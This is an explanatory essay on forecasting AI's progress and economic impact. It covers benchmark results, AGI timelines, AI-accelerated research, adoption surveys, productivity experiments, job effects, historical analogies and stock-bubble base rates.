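Epoch tested whether six AI models could automate its work by giving them eleven realistic tasks from it, including graphic design and drafting short research articles. It concluded "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a month after GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4. The best model varies even among tasks that a computer can check. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra was behind Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

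Scores can also depend heavily on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules an AI has to work out for itself. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with a different setup. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score. A forecast of 80% would have been much too high by the first score and much too low by the second.

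Being right about test scores also does not make a forecaster right about economic effects. Critics who think organisations set the pace of change can accept every number in Todd's table, because he agrees with them that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. Forecasters who expected AI to affect the wider economy slowly have so far been right, including many who were wrong about the models.

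Todd's supporters can reply that revenue, unlike a test score, shows what customers are willing to pay for. In 2025 the companies earned about twice as much from AI as even the people most excited about it had expected. This is the best evidence that AI's usefulness, and not only its test scores, is growing faster than people predicted. But the revenue is still small, since $100 billion a year is less than a tenth of 1% of the world's output. It also measures what customers spend on AI, which may be more or less than what they gain.

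Underestimating AI also does not rule out a bubble. Forecasters can underestimate revenue while investors, who may have expected far more, overpay for shares. "Hype" is the wrong word for the expectations of the superforecasters and most AI researchers, but it may still be right for those of the people financing data centres.

### What people who hold this view expect now

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He said in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer". His standard for AGI is high, requiring a system with the full range of human mental abilities. One test he has proposed is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

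His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of this before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65% (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). His forecasts have been unusually consistent. In 2011 he told an interviewer from the forum LessWrong that he thought human-level AI was as likely as not by 2028.

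Both men help run a company that sells AI, so they benefit if people believe them. Todd's rule for company leaders is to allow up to three times as long as they say, which would turn Hassabis's two to three years into two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. That may be too generous, because Todd tested the rule on promises about the next few months, and nobody can yet check whether it works for AGI.

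### AI that works on AI

Many people who hold this view think AI will soon speed up its own development. Understanding AI summarises the argument of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems reach human-level intelligence, rapidly improve themselves and greatly accelerate science and economic growth. If this is right, forecasts that extend current trends underestimate the pace of progress, and earlier technologies are a poor guide, because electric motors and railways did not do the research that improved them.

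A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build. Each later generation needs $d$ times as much work as the one before, because the easy improvements come first. But each new generation also helps researchers more, so that a given amount of work takes only a fraction $u$ of the time it took before. The generation after $n$ more steps then takes

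$$t_n = 12\,(d\,u)^n \text{ months}$$

If, with each generation, the work grows by a quarter ($d = 1.25$) and AI cuts the time by a fifth ($u = 0.8$), the two effects cancel, and every generation takes 12 months. If AI cuts the time by 36% ($u = 0.64$), the generations take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and any number of them would fit into five years. If it cuts the time by only a tenth, each generation takes longer than the last. An explosion therefore requires AI's help with research to grow faster than the problems get harder. In practice, a shortage of chips, electricity or time to run experiments would end the acceleration at some point.

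The claim that AI has no parallel is partly true. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them, and engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades. But people still had the ideas, so progress depended on the number of skilled people. If AI can do the research itself, a company could have as many researchers as it can afford to run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, so the number of researchers a company can run could grow quickly.

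AI already does part of this work, since programmers at AI companies use agents to write much of their code. Deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to automate because nobody can tell whether a choice was right until much later, which may be why agents did so badly in Kapoor and colleagues' test of open-ended research. People close to the work still take the possibility of automating it seriously. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026).

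## How widely and how deeply AI is used

In August 2026 about six in ten working-age Americans used generative AI, but American workers used it for only about one working hour in twenty. The microwave and electricity views both allow for this, while people who think forecasters have underestimated AI expect the hours to rise quickly. The trend in hours of use is therefore better evidence about the competing views than the number of users.

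### How many people and firms use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Their latest results, on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, show that 60.8% of adults in this age group used generative AI for some purpose in August 2026, and 40.5% of employed people used it for work. Two years earlier the figures were 45% and 33%, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of their research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

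Both shares had been higher in May 2026, at 62% and 45%. Each wave includes roughly 3,500 workers, so the share of workers would rarely fall by more than four points by chance alone. Use may dip in August, when many people are on holiday. That would fit the finding in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) that use at work grew faster between August and November 2025 than in any earlier quarter of the survey. The fall could also be the start of a plateau, and one wave is not enough to tell.

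The US Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms use AI most. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was between 21% and 24%.

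AI use is probably higher in the United States than in most of Europe. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, the highest share in the seven countries the St. Louis Fed compared.

### Why the surveys disagree

Three good surveys put AI adoption in the United States at 18%, 41% and 78% at the end of 2025. Allen, writing for the Federal Reserve, explains that they mostly counted different things. The 18% was the share of firms that used AI, the 41% was the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs, and the 78% was the share of workers whose employer used AI.

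The share of firms that use AI, the share of workers at those firms and the share of workers who use it themselves can differ widely within the same economy. Suppose there are ten firms. Nine have 10 employees each and don't use AI, while the tenth has 210 employees and does, though only a third of its staff use it themselves. Then 10% of firms use AI, 70% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 23% of workers use it. American employment is nearly as concentrated, since fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees but these firms employ 56% of the workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a paper based on the Census Bureau's survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

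The wording of the question matters almost as much. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". From November it asked about AI "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%, although few firms can have changed their behaviour in those weeks. A law firm that used AI only to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

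The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) estimates how much the Census Bureau's old wording missed. European statisticians ask firms about eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition, and count use for any purpose. Among European firms that used AI, only about 21% used it in production, while 35% used it in marketing or sales. If American firms resemble European ones in this respect, about 34% would have counted as users under the European method in early 2025, when the Census Bureau reported 7%.

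The Census Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The share of firms using AI went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Surveys of individuals also vary in what they ask. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The polling company Gallup offers a range of answers and counts people who use AI only a few times a year. Half of American employees used AI at work by that standard in early 2026, but only 13% used it daily, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). The loosest question is whether someone has ever used generative AI. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative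 AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of American adults said in November 2026 that they had. The CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has a reason to prefer a question that produces a high figure.

| Who was asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, before November 2025 | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | About 10% |
| Businesses, November 2026 | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 25% |
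| Workers, August 2026 | Generative AI for their job | 40.5% |
| Workers, early 2026 (Gallup) | AI at work, at least a few times a year | 50% |
| Adults, November 2026 (CCIA) | Generative AI, ever | 75% |

People can quote the bottom row to make AI look widespread or the top row to make it look like a fad.

### How much of the work it helps with

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask workers how many hours they spent using generative AI in the previous week. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* describes a further question, about how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. The answers allow a rough version of the measure that would test the microwave view, the time-weighted share of users' work that AI helps with:

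$$d = \frac{h + s}{a + s}$$

Here $h$ is the time people spent using AI and $s$ is the time they saved with it, both as shares of all work hours, and $a$ is the share of workers who use AI. The formula assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks. In August 2026, AI users worked about 40.5 of every 100 hours that Americans worked. They spent 5.3 of those hours using AI and saved another 2.1. Without AI, their work would have taken 42.6 hours, including 7.4 hours (17%) for the part that AI helped with.

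The table combines the tracker's figures with earlier ones from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

| | Workers using AI for work | Hours spent using AI | Hours saved | AI-assisted share of users' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 31–33% | 4.1% | 1.6% | About 17% |
| May 2026 | 45% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 18% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 17% |

AI's share of the average user's work has hardly changed in nearly two years, even though the models have improved greatly. The total time Americans spend using AI rose mainly because more people used it. The time saved per hour of use was also nearly the same, at about 23 minutes in late 2024 and 24 minutes in August 2026.

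This is the best evidence so far for the microwave view, but it has two weaknesses. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The average also includes many newcomers, who may use AI less than people who started in 2024, so longer-standing users may be using it more even though the average is flat. The St. Louis Fed summary gives some evidence that they are. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, even among people doing similar work. By contrast, there was little sign that microwave owners learned to cook more with theirs over time.

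The same researchers surveyed nearly 14,000 workers over four waves, asking which of the main tasks in their occupation they did with AI. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate of 50% or more among the workers who did them. The highest rate was 61%, for both reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports. The survey found no AI use for driving trucks or collecting biological samples from patients.

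A job's apparent suitability for AI explained only some of the differences in use. Researchers had predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% did, probably because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. Among special education teachers, 71% used it, about twice the predicted share. A teacher can plan lessons with AI without asking permission, while a medical secretary who puts patient records into a chatbot may be breaking the law. Privacy rules and managers' policies can change, so low use among medical secretaries supports the microwave view less than it would if the technology itself were the limit.

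Senior managers spend little time using AI themselves. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

AI agents could change these numbers most, because an agent can work for hours after a few minutes of instructions. A 2026 Gartner survey of technology executives found that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, but more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the fastest planned growth of any new technology in the survey. "Deployed" is a loose term, since a bank with one agent answering questions about opening hours would count. Gartner also notes that most deployments are narrow and that fully autonomous agents aren't ready for most business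 uses.

Firms' plans for AI used to be too optimistic. Research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by the technology news site TechInformed, compared what businesses told the Census Bureau they would do with what they did six months later. In late 2023 they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 they were about right, expecting a little over 20% and reaching just over 21%. This makes the plans for agents more believable, though those plans look two years ahead rather than six months.

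### Programmers with and without AI

Self-reported time savings are hard to trust, so experiments that time people with and without AI are valuable. The best known comes from METR, which also measures AI's time horizons. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and change, worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI.

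METR collected those data between February and June 2025, so the experiment tested the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, more than 800 tasks, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
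| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both ranges for late 2025 include zero, so the follow-up alone doesn't prove that AI saved any time. But METR thinks the follow-up probably understates the savings, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks in case they had to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

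Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI shortens eight of them by 10% and the other two by 80%. The average saving is 24%, but if the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment measures a saving of only 10%. TFD's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a similar pattern even among the tasks that developers did submit. AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, and by 12% where the developer had expected it to help a lot.

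The finding that AI slows programmers down is out of date and is not reliable evidence about the tools of late 2026. Newer evidence points to much larger gains but is less rigorous. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long the work in the public code of OpenAI's Codex would have taken an experienced developer without AI. It found that on a small but growing share of days, one person produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work.

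Programmers at AI companies are the most favorable case for AI, since they know the tools well and can test the results. Their use of AI is evidence of how far it can go in one occupation, but it is weak evidence about medical secretaries.

### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from a July report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. According to Fortune, the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and analysed 300 publicly known AI deployments. Another account gives 52 interviews and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Neither description suggests a random sample of companies.

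The MIT report defined success strictly, and the definition changed as the story spread. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report as saying that 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value" while the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Fortune wrote that the successful 5% had achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which is a different and harder test for a project meant to cut costs. A pilot that saved a company $200,000 a year would meet neither definition. If the company spent $500 million a year, the saving would be 0.04% of its costs, and its accountants would not notice it. Gintenreiter (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, also attributes the high failure rate to the strict definition.

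The claim also switches between counting pilots and counting organisations, which can give very different results. Suppose ten companies each run ten pilots, and five of the companies have one success each. Then 95% of the pilots have failed, but half of the companies have a pilot that worked.

The figure covers projects from before mid-2025, when few companies had tried agents, so it doesn't show how often pilots fail now. Better evidence supports the more modest claim that few firms could yet see AI's effect on their results. Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

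### Jobs, pay and productivity

If AI were saving users much time, some of the gain might reach their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of earnings and hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes the sample of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations at 7,000 workplaces, surveyed in late 2023 and 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who took up chatbots and for other workers. If both groups' pay rose by 6%, for example, the estimated effect of AI would be zero.

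A study of Danish workers ruled out chatbot effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. American users report saving about 5% of their hours, so if Danish users saved as much, most of the gain did not show up in their pay. Employers did create new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations somewhat more often, but too few moved to raise average earnings.

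The Danish data reflect the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, and some newer American figures are more worrying. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Interest rates and other conditions also changed after 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to AI. Brookings reviewed recent studies and considers the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

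Employers report that AI has had little effect on employment. When the Census Bureau asked around the start of 2026 how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% of businesses reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease, and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier. A firm that stops hiring graduates might still report no change, so these answers are compatible with Stanford's findings.

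National productivity has improved, but AI can explain only part of the improvement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, put output per hour in American nonfarm businesses 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year before. Over the quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures vary a lot, as Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, and the Bureau first estimated this quarter's growth rate at 3.6%.

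Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. After nearly seven years, it is about 5.4% higher than it would have been at the old rate. Workers say AI saves them 2.1% of their hours. If all of that time went into extra output, AI would account for about two-fifths of that gain, and for less if workers spent some of the time on longer breaks. Part of the gain must have other causes, because productivity growth was already faster before ChatGPT existed.

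*Mind the Gap*, a comparison of AI adoption in Europe and the United States, found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but it does not show that AI was the cause. Industries such as finance and software may adopt new tools quickly because they were already improving. Manufacturing, which electric motors transformed, has so far gained little. Its output per hour was 0.1% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

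### What each view expects next

The microwave, electricity and underestimation views all fit the present figures, but they predict different ones for the next few years.

| | Latest figure | Microwave | Electricity | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted share of users' work | 17% | Stays below a quarter in most occupations after adoption levels off | Rises slowly for a decade or more | Passes a quarter in several occupations outside software within two or three years |
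| Organisations with AI agents | 17% | Many more, for narrow jobs | Many more, but with large gains only where firms reorganise | More than 60% by 2028, with agents doing whole projects |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.4% a year | Falls back towards its old rate | Modest for years, then much faster | Speeds up before 2030 |

The view that forecasters are still underestimating AI is the easiest to test soon. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. If forecasters are underestimating AI, both numbers should turn out far too low. If productivity gains by 2029 are close to 1.4%, the people who predicted AI's test scores far more accurately than others will have been wrong about the economy.

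It will take longer to tell whether AI is more like the microwave or electricity, especially as the J-curve can hide early gains. The earliest useful evidence will probably come from new companies, just as the best early electric factories were new buildings. Yotzov and colleagues already find that younger firms use AI more. If they start to produce much more per worker than older rivals with the same tools, and the rivals then copy them, AI is following the pattern of electricity. If new firms also use AI mainly for drafting and summarising, and gain little from it, the microwave is the better comparison.

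## What a historical analogy can and cannot show

The claim that AI is following the pattern of electricity or the microwave oven is an argument from analogy. Philosophers have studied such arguments since Aristotle. They have not found a general rule that separates good ones from bad ones, but they have worked out what to check when judging one.

### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form:

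1. One thing, S, resembles another, T, in ways we already know about.
2. S also turns out to have a feature Q.
3. So we can expect T to have Q too, or something close to it.

In the microwave argument, S is the microwave oven, T is AI, and Q is the property of doing only a small part of the work. The conclusion of an argument by analogy is never certain, and sometimes the similarities don't support it. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that creatures might live on them. These similarities are real, but they are not enough to make a planet habitable.

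More similarities don't necessarily make an analogy stronger. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse concluded in 1966 that an analogy supports a prediction only if the features the two cases share are causally connected to the predicted one. Paul Bartha's later version requires a clear connection between the shared and predicted features in the known case, and no known difference in the new case that would break that connection.

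Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. He knew that pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, and he guessed that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he had no causal explanation linking this property to the other twelve. From the analogy he concluded only that the idea deserved a test ("Let the experiment be made"). An analogy without a known causal connection can therefore show what is worth testing. Franklin could test his guess with a metal rod, but a forecast about AI in 2040 has no quick test, so the causal connection matters more.

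People who compare AI to past technologies seldom say which similarity they mean. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) gives the example of the printing press. Someone who calls AI the new printing press may be talking about how widely it spreads text, how it weakens existing authorities, or how fast it changes culture, and each would be a different forecast. The paper also separates a technology's unavoidable effects from those that depend on people's choices. Printing was bound to produce thousands of identical copies, but it split the Catholic Church only because of particular translations into everyday languages and the protection of local princes.

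The same distinction applies to the microwave oven. Physics made the surface of the food damp, while the oven's low status depended on people's attitudes. Only the physical limit would hold in any country or decade. But Qadri and colleagues admit that the line can be hard to draw for a new technology. An AI model's answers are hard to trace back to their sources, and the researchers are unsure whether this is unavoidable or results from companies choosing not to publish their training data or build auditing tools.

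### Microwaves, electricity, railways and AI compared

| | Microwave oven | Factory electricity | Railways | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is performance fixed at purchase? | Yes | Mostly for the motor, but not for the factory around it | Routes are fixed, but trains can improve | No, subscribers get new models |
| Range of tasks | Narrow, mainly heating moist food | Wide, driving almost any machine | Narrow, but useful to most industries | Wide, covering most work with text, images and code |
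| Reorganisation needed for large gains | Some, which few households thought worthwhile | A great deal, often a new building | Some, by businesses seeking distant customers | Probably a great deal, but mostly of records, jobs and rules |
| Cost of building ahead of demand | Low | Low for a factory buying motors, high for power companies | Very high | Very high |
| Who captured the gains? | Mostly households | Factories that reorganised and their customers, while many investors in power lost money | Mostly passengers, farmers and shopkeepers | Not yet known |

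The entries are judgements, and the AI column could change. *AI and the Economy* describes AI's capabilities as still improving with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. If they stopped improving, AI's first answer would be closer to the microwave's.

Households made only limited use of the microwave because it couldn't brown food without extra equipment and they already had a stove. The first cause doesn't apply to AI, which improves after purchase and does far more kinds of work. The second may apply, because employees already have good enough ways of doing their jobs. The comparison is therefore reasonable for particular tasks, such as a short email that takes less time to write than to check when AI drafts it, but it is poor evidence about AI's share of all work.

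The electricity comparison supports the claim that large gains from AI will come only after reorganisation, because the need to reorganise delayed the gains in factories and AI users probably have the same need. It gives much less support to any estimate of how many years this will take, because the forty-year delay came largely from long-lived buildings.

AI most resembles the railways in its financing. In both cases, companies built on a huge scale for customers they expected later, often with borrowed money. But the railways are a weaker guide to how long the AI investment will stay useful, because track lasted for decades and the chips in a data centre age much faster.

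### Which cases people remember

People remember technologies that failed in funny ways and those that changed the world. Almost nobody compares AI to the dishwasher, which did roughly what its makers promised and is now in three-quarters of American homes. The examples that come easily to mind will therefore include too few ordinary successes and make extreme outcomes seem more common than they are.

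Sceptics who cite the microwave should also consider technologies that experts underrated. *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, gives many examples. Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Bell Labs' lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light had never been important in telephone communications. By the early 1990s, companies were installing fibre-optic cables that could each use laser light to carry nearly 1.5 million conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic cable of 1966.

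Rosenberg thinks forecasters make these mistakes because new technologies start out crude. The president of IBM had some reason to expect little demand for computers around 1949, when a computer filled a large room and depended on thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

The mobile phone is a better-documented case because companies published numbers. In 1980 Motorola forecast 207,399 phones in ten major American markets in 2000, according to Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be*. The whole country had 109 million mobile phone users in 2000, so even if only a tenth of them lived in those ten markets, Motorola's figure was more than 50 times too low. AT&T forecast 900,000 subscribers nationwide, according to *McCaw/AT&T History*. That was about 120 times too low.

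These errors lasted for years. Tim Kelly of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, wrote in a mid-1990s paper, *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, that equipment makers, network operators and consultancies had "consistently underestimated" the market for a decade. An ITU table shows that around 1991 a consultancy forecast 1.9 million European subscribers to the new digital networks by 1995. There were more than 7 million by the middle of that year. Motorola stood to gain from optimism about the mobile phones it made, so a seller's forecast isn't always too high.

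These cases don't show that experts usually underrate new technologies, because Rosenberg deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. He notes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. Suppose experts assess 1,000 new technologies, of which 50 eventually become important. The experts dismiss 30 of those 50 and 900 of the other 950. A historian who studies only the 50 important technologies finds that experts wrongly dismissed 60% of them. But of the 930 technologies the experts dismissed, only 30, or about 3%, became important.

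People can also choose a comparison to fit what they already believe. Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, including electricity, nuclear weapons, an alien, a trick and a "blurry JPEG of the web". He points out that several analogies are always available for a new technology, and that each supports a different approach to regulating it. Somebody who wants strict rules, for example, can call AI a weapon rather than a tool.

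The choice of analogy can influence people, though perhaps less than many assume. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend law-and-order policies than people who read about it as a "virus". Most people in both groups recommended those policies.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how to read history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, as sceptics expect AI to do. But he thinks each technology builds on earlier ones, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He and a sceptic can therefore agree on every past date and still disagree about the future.

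Such long series have misled people before. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and came to believe that human thought was accelerating in the same way. He predicted that the pace of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini's claim applies less to measurable questions. Forecasters who disagreed about AI's test scores in 2025 found out within a year or two who was right.

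### Counting cases

Counting all the cases of a certain kind is one way to avoid picking convenient ones. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* found bubbles after 37 of 51 major innovations (73%).

With only 51 cases, the underlying rate could be quite different from 73%. Just as a fair coin can come up heads 60 times in 100 throws, an underlying rate of 65% could produce 37 bubbles by chance. A standard formula gives the range of rates that fit the count reasonably well:

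$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, 37/51, and $n$ is 51. Setting $z$ to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The result is 71% plus or minus 12 points, or about 59% to 83%.

This range accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that the 51 cases are independent and that AI is typical of them. AI may well not be typical, because better-known innovations were more likely to have a bubble, according to INFORMS's research summary, *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018).

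The answer also depends on what forecasters count. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, studied American industries whose share prices had risen sharply over two years, and counted a crash if prices fell by at least 40% within the next two. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, studied national stock markets since 1900.

| Past cases | Outcome | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Major innovations, 1825–2000 | A bubble in the innovating companies' shares | 73% |
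| US industries that beat the market by 50 points in two years | A fall of at least 40% within two years | 20% |
| The same, by 100 points | The same | 53% |
| The same, by 150 points | The same | 80% |
| National stock markets that doubled within three years | Less than half that value five years later | 10% |
| National stock markets in general | Less than half the starting value five years later | 6% |

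These figures don't contradict each other. The industry figures are more useful to someone who owns only AI shares, and Goetzmann's are more useful to someone who owns shares in every large company. But it is unclear which row applies to AI shares. Chipmakers alone may have beaten the market by much more than a group that includes cloud and software companies, so a forecaster can change the estimated risk of a crash by changing which companies count as "AI".

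The industry figures are also less certain than they look. Of the 40 cases in which an industry beat the market by at least 100 points, 21 crashed, which gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 67% for the crash rate. This interval is probably too narrow, because some cases were parts of the same event. For example, software, computer hardware, electronics and measuring equipment in the late 1990s were all part of the dot-com bubble.

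A high risk of a crash doesn't necessarily make shares a bad investment. Greenwood and colleagues found that industries whose share prices had risen sharply did about as well as the market, on average, over the next two years. Some kept rising. American healthcare shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained more than 65% a year for three years. Even in the 21 cases that crashed, prices rose by another 30% on average before peaking. Goetzmann criticises people who dwell on a few famous crashes, because a national market that had doubled in three years was about twice as likely to double again within five years as to halve.

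### Share prices and usefulness

A share price reflects investors' guesses about a company's future profits, so it can fall for many reasons unrelated to whether the technology works. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) examined more than a million patents and found that during bubbles, innovations raised their owners' share prices 40% more than later results justified. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million to a company, but investors add $14 million to the company's value. When they correct the mistake, the company loses $4 million in value, although the invention is as useful as before.

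The 73% figure shows that bubbles can form around technologies of lasting importance, since all 51 innovations in that study were major ones. To use a crash as evidence that a technology is useless, we would also need to know how often bubbles form around technologies that fail.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to become a major technology or a minor one. If bubbles form around 73% of technologies of both kinds, a bubble in AI shares leaves the odds even. If they form around 73% of major technologies and 90% of minor ones, the chance that AI is a major one falls only slightly, to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.90), or about 45%. A crash can still delay a useful technology by cutting off its funding, as one did for the Northern Pacific railway. The reason for the crash also matters, because news that customers were abandoning AI would be evidence against its usefulness even if share prices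 didn't move.

### The objection that AI is new

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts historical parallels for a different reason. He argues that people who feel uncertain turn to history and find a story with a reassuring ending. They compare today's politics to fascism, which was defeated, or a new weapon to the nuclear arms race, which the world survived. These comparisons comfort people partly because nobody spells out the ending. He thinks the danger is that we underestimate how new our situation is.

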